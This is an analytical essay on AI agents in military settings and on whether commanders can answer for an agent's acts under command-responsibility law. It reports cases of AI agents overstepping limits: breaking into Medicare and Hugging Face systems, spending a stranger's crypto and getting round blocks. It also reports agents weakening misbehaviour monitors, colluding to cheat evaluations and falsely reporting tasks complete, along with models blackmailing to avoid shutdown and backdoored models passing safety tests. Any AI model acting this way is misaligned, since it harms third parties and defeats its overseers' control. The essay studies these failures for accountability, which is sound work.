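Suppose an officer sets a threshold that lets the system block a computer whenever it is at least 90% sure of an attack. If its confidence figures are accurate, up to one block in ten could hit a harmless machine. The officer doesn't approve each block but has accepted that rate of error in advance. This arrangement would fit Eubank's rule that humans are responsible for risk, and the record would show who chose the threshold and when.

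This approach works only if the confidence figures are accurate. Panoptic Junction, the command's existing monitoring system, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, Pugh said in October. An officer cannot determine the rate of false alarms from that figure, and this rate matters at least as much once software acts on what it detects.

The stop switch may not help if a person takes more than a few seconds to realise that something is wrong, because the action may no longer be pending. The undo function can restore a blocked connection, but by then an artillery unit may have been unable to receive messages for ten minutes.

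In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh said he expects the system to respond together with a human operator at first and "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. In October, Eubank asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act.

### ECHOTRIBBLE, an agent that reports little

The same command is planning a tool to attack an adversary's networks, on nearly opposite terms. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents The Intercept uncovered about this programme, ECHOTRIBBLE. According to its project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Army wants it to report back as little as possible, conceal any messages it must send, and erase itself when finished. Operators can set triggers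 beforehand that determine what it attacks and where.

The command and its innovation centre set the requirements and the rules of engagement, according to Tom's Hardware. They considered 65 proposals and heard from five companies in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that they then selected one candidate for a future contract, and that there is no sign that a tool is in use. The plan suggests that Eubank could not easily repeat his assurances once such a tool was in service, though it doesn't make them false, because they concerned the agents he had at the time.

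The Army has a sensible reason for wanting silence, since any message out of an enemy's network could give the operation away. Commanders may let a reconnaissance patrol stay off the radio for days for the same reason, but when it returns they can question the soldiers separately and compare their accounts. An agent that has erased itself can't be questioned, and its human team can't check its work or use its mistakes for retraining.

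Before launch, a commander could know how such an agent behaved in tests, which triggers the operators set, and what intelligence officers believed about the target. During the mission, the commander would know very little. Afterwards, other sources might show that the target had stopped working, but not what else the agent had accessed or changed on the way.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asks what would happen if the route led through an American water utility that the adversary was also using. If the utility failed that night, the commander might be unable to tell whether the agent, the adversary or an ordinary fault had caused it. Hearing no bad news would not be reassuring either, because a silent agent sends none whether it strays or not. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage.

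Most of the accountability would therefore have to fall on the people who, before the launch, wrote the requirement for silence, approved the rules of engagement and chose the triggers. A commander who launches such an agent chooses to do so knowing that little information will come back, which weakens "I didn't know" as an excuse. How far that excuse would help in a criminal court depends on the "should have known" test in the law of command responsibility.

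The Army could recover some of the missing knowledge without giving up stealth altogether. It could require the agent to send one short record at the end of its mission, and use separate software to restrict the agent to a fixed list of networks. Sending the record would slightly raise the risk of discovery, and the list would sometimes stop the agent short of its target. A commander can weigh these drawbacks before launch, but may never learn of the damage from an unrecorded detour.

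## Incidents and tests in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

A much-repeated story about a military AI turning on its own side describes a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and lost points when the operator vetoed a strike, so it killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for that, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

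The society published a summary of the talk, and news media around the world reported it. The Air Force then denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story therefore doesn't show how often agents act beyond their orders, but it does describe a real mechanism. If training rewards an agent for destroying sites but not for accepting a veto, any action that gets rid of vetoes raises its score, and penalizing one such action leaves the others available. Few records of real agents were available for comparison in 2023, but there are many more now, nearly all from civilian companies.

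### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had left one another messages on one of OpenAI's file-sharing services, first to plan their cheating in a cyber assessment and later to plan the attack on Hugging Face.

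In a similar episode, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. This became public only because outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had previously received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the agents' activity.

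According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in the technical documents that accompany new models. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. How soon outsiders heard of an incident therefore depended partly on how staff had classified it. Army Cyber Command's claim that none of its agents have strayed also depends partly on how it classifies incidents.

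OpenAI then began to publish incidents under a new framework. The first six came out in September, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. The list then stood at 19, most of them from May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, gives details of the October four:

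- A model needed to buy something for its task, found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid from it. Its written reasoning raised the question of permission. It went ahead on the grounds that the details were public, that somebody might steal the money anyway and that the owner had probably abandoned it.
- A model looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system and changed it, and kept its access even after the changes had gone. It downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators.
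- A government website blocked a model's request for hospital data. The model found a way round the block and took figures on hospital beds covering 24 years. Its reasoning questioned the ethics of this several times along the way.
- A model in an isolated environment knew that it was not allowed to use the web, and reached it through outside services. It went on developing this method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over.

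The first three cases look like agents trying too hard to finish a job. The fourth is harder to explain that way, because the agent no longer needed the forbidden access to do the job.

A second AI model, assigned to check the answers about hospital beds, marked some right and some wrong and did not consistently flag the breach. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argued in September that this kind of grading may have caused the Hugging Face attack. If the grader misses cheating, the model still gets the reward, so training makes it more likely to cheat again. Bengio's hypothesis concerns one incident, but the mechanism is close to the one in Hamilton's story.

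OpenAI also reported in October that some of its agents had weakened an internal system meant to flag misbehaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas (2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

These incidents and tests don't give a reliable rate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If that means two billion, the 19 published incidents come to about one in 100 million runs. The true rate is probably much higher, because the graders missed some breaches and most runs may have given the agent nothing to break into. But even the lower rate would matter to an army. If each of the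 2 million weekly users of GenAI.mil gave agents ten tasks a week, there would be a case roughly every five weeks.

### The Medicare portal breach

The case with the fullest public record concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026, as part of an evaluation, OpenAI's research team asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, later called the task "benign".

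The agent approached four government websites. Information Age reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles described its dealings with that site more mildly, saying in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) that on three of the four sites the agent did only what a member of the public might do.

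On the fourth, the Medicare statistics portal, the agent was repeatedly blocked. According to OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia, which runs the portal, the agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

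The agent acted beyond its orders, in the sense used for the river patrol. Nobody had told it to break in, and although nobody seems to have explicitly told it not to, a request to research spending can't reasonably be read as permission to enter a closed server. The blocks made that limit even clearer.

The dates below come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and from Information Age's timeline, which draws on e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament.

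| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a mailbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the e-mail in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
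| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old runs. Its managers could therefore say they had not known about the breach for the first 54 days, but not for the next 29. The company told ITPro that it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts".

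The government was slow as well. Its systems had not detected the intrusion, and the warning took nine days to get from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the e-mail arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### Who answered for the breach

Albanese complained to Altman by telephone about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry heard from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said the company had learnt that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He promised immediate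 notification in future, extra monitoring during training, and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

Kwon answered for the company as a whole. The people closest to the event have apparently not had to answer in public. They are whoever set the task, whoever decided to run a model without the usual safeguards while it could reach the internet, and whoever let four weeks pass before the e-mail went out. An army would normally ask for those names first, because it holds whoever was in command at each point accountable.

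Australia's federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and Australia prohibits computer intrusions. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should try enforcing such laws before writing new ones. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but without an investigation that claim remains largely untested. One difficulty for a prosecution is that prosecutors would ordinarily look for a person who intended the intrusion, and OpenAI maintains that nobody did.

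In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It will also consider a criminal offence of failure to prevent, which would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harmful activity by its model, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prosecutors would then not need to show that anyone intended the act.

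The delay would be a problem in an army too. People at the river notice the shells at once, but the drone's flight across the water harms nobody and leaves only a line in a log. If nobody reads that log for 54 days, the company commander keeps sending out patrols with an assistant that ignores limits.

### The argument of *Off Target*

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already argued that armed forces should treat misalignment as a separate problem. Its March 2026 working paper, *Off Target*, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability in several ways. A more capable model usually fixes unreliability but can make misalignment worse, because a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them. Misalignment can also stay hidden in testing, since a wrong objective may produce the right behaviour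 until conditions change. And a misaligned system's errors all push in the same direction, so they are less likely to cancel out.

Two old experiments show how a system can learn the wrong objective. In one, human evaluators watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, an agent learned to run through obstacle courses to a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Similarly, a military assistant trained in exercises where every vehicle was hostile might learn to find any vehicle, not just hostile ones.

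CNAS's evidence on recent models comes partly from Anthropic's 2025 simulations, in which models with access to a fictional company's e-mail discovered an executive's affair. Leading models regularly used it for blackmail to avoid being shut down. CNAS concedes that critics have reasonably called such scenarios unrealistic and that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in real use. CNAS also cites conversations resembling real use, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its own reasoning contradicted the claims.

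Testing may miss a model's tendency to misbehave. In some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave badly only when a certain trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that testing can miss misalignment that was deliberately trained in, but not how often training produces hidden misalignment by accident.

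CNAS also thinks that misalignment may be more likely in military settings. War produces situations that models weren't trained for, and enemies try to create more of them. Soldiers must sometimes deceive and keep secrets, which conflicts with the honesty and harmlessness that developers usually train into models. Some evidence suggests that fiction about hostile AI in the training data makes models behave worse, and CNAS worries about stories in which a military AI turns on its operators. If this is right, retellings of Hamilton's thought experiment have made the behavior it describes very slightly more likely.

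The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." CNAS accepts the urgency but replies that the advantage will go to whoever can field reliable systems. Which position is right depends largely on how soon failures become visible. If an agent fails early and visibly, an army can repair it, and moving fast makes sense. If the failure stays hidden until the agent has more tools and more authority, fielding it early mostly increases the damage. The Medicare breach is closer to the second case, although it did little damage.

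The strategy also affects who deserves blame, because senior officials have accepted imperfect alignment on behalf of the whole force. When an assistant exceeds its orders because it is imperfectly aligned, it would be hard to treat the sergeant or the company commander as the only people who took the risk. The commander still answers to superiors, including some who approved the policy.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

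Nobody was trying to mislead the agents in OpenAI's incidents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that people were trying to mislead. They ran six agents for two weeks in early 2026, each on its own virtual machine, with memory, e-mail, a chat server and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, the person with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many of them tried to break the systems through impersonation, manipulation and planted instructions.

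The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran in loops that wasted resources, and passed unsafe practices on to one another. One agent lacked a tool to delete a confidential email, so it disabled its email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the system showed otherwise.

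The paper also describes five cases in which the agents withstood attacks, including a refusal to help forge e-mails and a rejected attempt at manipulation. The study can't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and one successful attack was enough to prove a weakness.

These agents also seldom worked on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues place them at the second of five levels above no autonomy. They could carry out defined sub-tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. So an agent can ask constantly about trivial matters and still fail to ask when a task is beyond it.

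Obeying a stranger is an especially serious failure in an army, where authority depends on who is speaking. A human scout who hears an odd order over the radio can ask for a password or recognise that the voice is wrong. The agents in the study often relied on a displayed name to identify the speaker. If the river assistant accepted orders from anyone who wrote in the sergeant's style, an enemy could imitate that style to give it orders.

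The spread of unsafe practices between agents matters for the Cyber Protection Team of agents that Army Cyber Command has mapped out. If one agent began closing alerts without examining them, others might copy it, and the human checkers could mistake the agents' agreement for confirmation.

### Sorting the cases by cause

An agent may exceed its orders because it misread them, malfunctioned, was tampered with or was misaligned. The hospital-bed and wallet cases are the clearest examples of misalignment. In both, the agent raised the question of permission or ethics in its reasoning and then went ahead, which meets the test in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The Hugging Face and wiki episodes are probably examples of misalignment too, since agents that swap tips on cheating have not misunderstood the purpose of an evaluation.

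It is less clear whether the agent in the Medicare breach knew it was exceeding its instructions. OpenAI found the breach while looking for misaligned activity, and the repeated blocks the agent got round gave it plenty of warning. But the public record covers the agent's actions and little of its reasoning at the time. It may have treated the blocks as technical faults, as a person might reload a page that fails to open, in which case it misread them, though recklessly.

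Most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* resulted from tampering, because the researchers deliberately posed as owners and planted instructions. The loops look like malfunctions. The incident in which an agent disabled an e-mail client falls between a malfunction and a misread order. The agent recognized that it should protect a secret, but it lacked the right tool and responded with a grossly disproportionate measure.

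The causes seen in these cases reflect what researchers looked for and published, so they don't show that misalignment is the most common. OpenAI found misalignment because it was searching for it, and Shapira and colleagues found tampering because they invited attackers. Ordinary misreadings happen every day, but hardly anyone publishes them. An army at war should expect all four causes at once, and an enemy who knows about the first two will try to make tampering look like them.

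None of the agents in these cases appears to have had a larger aim of its own. They lacked data, money or a better score, and took it. In the river incident, an assistant could request fire on the people in the vehicle without hating them, just because the request counted as progress on its task and the sergeant's limit counted as an obstacle.

### From offices and laboratories to the field

The strongest reason for caution is that the companies were testing under unusual conditions. The Medicare agent ran without normal safeguards. OpenAI says that in a separate group of incidents, outside evaluators also ran its models with reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary use. A product issued to a soldier should have stronger safeguards. But an army may ask for some to be removed, since a model that won't answer questions about weapons is of little use to an artillery battery. Nobody knows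 well how removing one safeguard affects the others.

The river assistant also has less access than most of the agents in these incidents, which could reach the internet or found a way to, and so could stray into thousands of systems. It has two drones and one message link. This makes it less likely to stray, but straying would be no less serious because the link leads to guns.

AI agents' tendency to work round obstacles seems likely to carry over to military use, because it doesn't depend on the subject of the task. Soldiers' agents will constantly meet refusals, such as a locked database, a drone that another unit has reserved, or a boundary on a map. Some refusals are faults that a good assistant should get past, such as a jammed channel, but others are orders. Civilian agents have repeatedly failed to tell the two apart, or have told them apart and carried on anyway. Software that labels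 a refusal as an order and blocks the action would probably help more than another instruction.

Supervision in the field will mostly be worse than in a laboratory. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, even though it had complete logs and a security team and wasn't in combat. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is adding real-time monitoring to its cyber tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A patrol can't bring a monitoring team, but a headquarters might monitor the patrol's AI assistant while the radio link holds.

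The biggest uncertainty is whether military work itself changes how agents behave. CNAS notes that research on this is limited, and recommends test environments that closely copy real military systems. It also wants exercises in which a human team plays a misaligned model, with the same e-mail and code access the model would have, to find out whether the safeguards would catch it. An advantage of these exercises is that they don't depend on the model's behaviour. If a model recognises that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 often seemed to, the Army could learn mainly how it behaves when tested.

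## Command responsibility from Yamashita to the Rome Statute, applied to an AI

Command responsibility fits the river incident badly, mainly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A prosecutor would probably still try it first when an agent's unauthorised act kills civilians, because courts developed it for generals who had not ordered their troops' crimes.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

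General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until September 1945, while his troops murdered civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. After the surrender, an American military commission tried him on the charge that he "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his troops, as quoted in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*. Prosecutors did not accuse him of ordering the killings. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, the commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, and the US Army hanged him on 23 February 1946.

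Yamashita's lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from his troops. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946, and the majority left it to the officers on the commission to judge what he had done to prevent the crimes. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the prosecution had not accused Yamashita of knowing about the crimes. Later versions of the doctrine all require knowledge or at least some fault in not knowing, so lawmakers seem to have taken his objection seriously.

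In 1977 states wrote the duty into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their forces know the law of war, to prevent breaches and to punish them where necessary, according to *Duty of commanders* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Article 86 makes superiors responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have concluded there was one, and did not take all feasible measures. *Command Responsibility* (2021), by the US Army lawyer Miller, notes that the United States has not ratified the protocol but supports many of its provisions.

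The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia then defined control in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured inmates. Its judgments, in 1998 and on appeal in 2001, held that a superior needs effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A formal appointment creates only a presumption of control, and someone without an appointment can have control in fact. The tribunal also required that the superior had at least some general information that gave notice of the crimes (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*).

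Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), goes into more detail. To convict a military commander, the court must find that:

- the accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over certain forces
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
- the accused knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing it or about to
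- the accused did not take all the "necessary and reasonable measures" open to them, whether to prevent the crime, to repress it or to refer it for investigation and prosecution
- the crime was a result of the accused's failure to exercise control properly.

Many lawyers count only three elements: the relationship between superior and subordinate, the superior's knowledge, and the failure to act. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) does the same. For software, it helps to list the crime separately. Civilian superiors, such as a manufacturer's managers, face a more lenient test than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them (*Rome Statute*, Public.Law).

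The ICC's main case on Article 28 is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader and politician. In 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges convicted him in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, largely because they found that the trial judges had misjudged which measures he could have taken from another country. Anya and Olorunfemi observe that the court now emphasises a commander's motivation and geographical remoteness.

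### Can software be part of a commander's forces?

The company commander is the most obvious person to charge in the river case, because the commander had authority over the sergeant and approved the assistant's link to the artillery. Assume the dead civilians were in the vehicle and no military target was nearby. If a human scout had recognised them as civilians and called in fire anyway, the scout would have committed a war crime, and a court could turn directly to what the commander knew and did. If the scout had honestly mistaken them for soldiers, there would be no crime and therefore no case against the commander.

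If the assistant takes the scout's place, the court must first decide whether software can belong to a commander's "forces". Buchan and Tsagourias, writing about autonomous cyber weapons, think it can, because such a weapon works within the same system of orders, supervision and correction as soldiers. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) argues that only people can be subordinates.

Both sides use a list of ten signs of effective control from the Bemba trial. Several apply to the assistant, since the company commander can give it orders, send it to the front, withdraw it and check whether it complies. Promotion, discipline and a shared ideology are also on the list, but they make no sense for an assistant. Spadaro adds that commanders decide where to send all their weapons, yet nobody calls the other weapons subordinates. The assistant does resemble a subordinate more than a howitzer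 does, because it interprets orders in plain language. But Article 87 of the protocol covers members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and that wording favours Spadaro.

Even if a court agreed with Buchan and Tsagourias, the outcome would depend on why the assistant requested fire. In their view, a weapon remains under command if it carries out an order differently because it processed the information differently, but not if it goes rogue and pursues a goal outside the commander's framework, in which case the commander is not liable. So the company commander could be liable if the assistant misread an order but not if it was misaligned, even if the drone track and the message were identical. Defence lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that the assistant was misaligned, and investigators might be unable to prove them wrong.

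This exception for rogue weapons is doubtful. A soldier who murders for private reasons also acts outside the commander's plan, and the commander's responsibility usually depends on whether he or she could have stopped or punished the soldier. The company commander could have had the assistant switched off at any time, whatever its goal.

### Where Article 28 fails

The harder problem is establishing that a crime occurred. The war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to intentionally direct an attack at them. The battery officer believed the sergeant had seen an enemy target, and the sergeant knew nothing about the request. That leaves the assistant's actions, and Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways to find a crime in them.

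One could argue that software can have the required mental state. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. If the assistant had classified the people as civilians and predicted that shells would kill them, it was arguably aware in this sense. Spadaro objects that criminal intent means more than registering facts, because it implies that the actor deserves blame.

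Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to base command responsibility on a subordinate's forbidden act, whatever the state of mind behind it. They point out that a commander must intervene before a crime is complete, and that a court can convict a commander even if the subordinate who killed civilians is excused because of mental impairment. They also rely on the Halilović judgment of 2005, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal treated command responsibility as the commander's own failure of duty, separate from the subordinates' guilt.

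Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions for particular people in particular circumstances, whereas a machine can never form the intent. Another difficulty is that, if a forbidden act were enough, a commander could apparently also be liable for a human scout's honest mistake, which would change the law substantially. Buchan and Tsagourias could limit their rule to machines, but would then have to explain why commanders should answer more strictly for software than for soldiers.

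Most scholars agree with Spadaro. According to Heller (2023), an international lawyer who otherwise defends autonomous weapons, nearly all critics and supporters accept that command responsibility does not apply between a human commander and a machine. As written, then, Article 28 does not cover an AI's acts, because an AI is not part of a commander's "forces". Even if a court read "forces" broadly enough to include an AI, the AI's acts would not count as "crimes". The other elements would still decide the case if lawmakers removed these obstacles or if a human subordinate turned out to be guilty.

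### What the company commander should have known

The company commander did not know the strike was coming, so prosecutors would have to rely on the "should have known" standard. At an early stage of the Bemba case, ICC judges read this standard as imposing an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that commanders therefore cannot plead ignorance of the technology, and that reports of defects count as warnings even if they come from the press. They also argue that a reasonable commander does not use a weapon in a setting where nobody has tested it, or where its behaviour cannot be predicted or controlled.

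Asking whether the assistant could send a fire request without the sergeant would have revealed the danger at the river. A commander who approved the link without asking was arguably negligent. But Article 28 requires that the commander should have known about crimes that were happening or about to happen, and knowing that software can send a message falls well short of that.

An agent's memory makes the standard harder to apply. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon in Yemen's capital, Sana'a, that fires on a house and kills ten civilians. It had learned in an earlier war that snipers used houses like this one. The three officers involved in deploying it had all used the same model before without incident. Scherer concludes that an officer would need both training on the model and familiarity with what that particular unit had learned. If the river company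 has a dozen assistants, each with its own memory of past missions, good behaviour by eleven is limited evidence of how the twelfth will behave.

Chris Jenks, a law professor, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) that developers build a tolerance for risk into a system before any commander receives it. Developers may even want some unpredictability, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Jenks therefore doubts it is fair to assume that commanders are properly informed.

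The same test applies to ECHOTRIBBLE, the planned Army cyber weapon that would report as little as possible and erase itself. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may be unable to predict what a weapon does inside a closed network, or to discover a crime there. But they also think a reasonable commander would not launch a weapon under those conditions without reliable grounds for predicting its behaviour, so "I didn't know" would be a weak defence under Article 28. It would be stronger before a court that, like the Yugoslavia tribunal, requires the commander to have had information that gave notice of the crime.

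### Measures, causation and punishment

The company commander could do nothing in the minutes before the guns fired, because nobody had reported the request. A court would therefore look at the approval some weeks earlier. Spadaro draws examples of suitable measures from the Bemba trial judgment, such as training operators in how a system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it. Commanders can also limit where and when it operates. At the river, removing the assistant's ability to write fire requests, or requiring the sergeant's confirmation, would have been enough. The Bemba appeal might help this commander less than it helped Bemba, since distance makes it harder to discipline troops but not much harder to change a software permission.

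The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* says the case law is unclear on whether a commander's failure must have contributed to the crimes, although Article 28 includes the words "as a result". Causation is difficult to prove with human troops, because a well-trained soldier may still commit murder, but it is easy to prove with the assistant, which could not have sent the request without the permission.

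The comparison with soldiers is weakest on punishment. A commander must discipline an offender or refer the case to someone who can, and neither is possible with software. Spadaro infers that the commander lacks the material ability that effective control requires. This may go too far, because the Čelebići test is the ability to prevent *or* punish offences, and the company commander could prevent them. Buchan and Tsagourias take "repress" in its ordinary sense of restraining, so repairing the software or withdrawing it from the field would count as repression.

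Such repairs still differ from the punishments some countries impose on companies, which have no minds either. A fine or a lost licence also hurts the managers and owners, who can change how the company behaves, while withdrawing one assistant from one patrol puts no such pressure on anyone.

### Charges against the people themselves

Prosecutors can also charge people for their own acts. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have read this to require virtual certainty that the result will follow. The battery officer, who ordered the guns to fire at that vehicle, comes closest, but an honest mistake about the target rules out the offence. Heller stresses that a soldier who destroys an ambulance in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent.

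Customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing that a crime could result. That standard would cover the company commander only if the commander had realised, when approving the link, that the assistant might call in fire on civilians. A programmer may have known more. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The programmer knows about the flaw, but the officer who activates the weapon does not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That conviction would be open to doubt, because aiding normally requires someone else to commit a crime, and the officer committed none.

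No one is directly liable for deaths that no one intended or recklessly caused. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) finds that this holds whether lawyers compare an autonomous weapon to an ordinary weapon or to a rogue soldier.

An American officer would more likely face a court-martial than the ICC, which the United States has not joined. US law on what a commander must know is less strict than Yamashita's fate suggests. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the company that massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. According to a legal text from his case, reproduced by Digital History, a combat commander has a duty to ensure that noncombatants are treated humanely. But the military judge told the jury that it could hold Medina responsible as a commander only if he actually knew of the killings and wrongfully failed to act. The jury acquitted him in 1971.

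Dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal law, is a more promising charge. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. They don't need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime or that anyone intended to harm civilians, so the charge avoids both obstacles in Article 28.

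A dereliction charge then depends on what the duty was. If standing orders required the company commander to review an agent's permissions before approving a link, and the commander skipped the review, the case is fairly strong. The battery officer would be in a similar position if the battery's procedures required spoken confirmation of each request. Without such written rules, prosecutors would have to rely on custom or a general duty to supervise, and the defence could reply that the Army had never explained what supervising an agent involves. The case against the sergeant looks weak, because the sergeant set a clear limit and had no warning that the assistant had broken it.

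An army that wants to use this charge in cases involving AI agents therefore has to write down the duties beforehand. Even then, the penalties are far lower than for a war crime, and the civilians' families would get only a finding that someone neglected those duties. Separately, superiors can punish an officer who has committed no crime.

### After the first logged deviation

Suppose the assistant had broken the same kind of limit two weeks before the strike by sending a drone across the river. Nobody was hurt. The company commander read about the flight in the log and kept the assistant in service.

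Spadaro thinks a first malfunction will often leave nobody criminally responsible, but puts both the operator and the superior on notice. To avoid liability after that, the superior might have to withdraw the system until it is fixed. Heller agrees that an operator who kept using a weapon after it had acted unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. In Jenks's example, a commander knows that a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled aircraft have each mistaken a school for an enemy command post. If the commander sends both out again and they keep hitting the wrong buildings, the commander can be liable for both.

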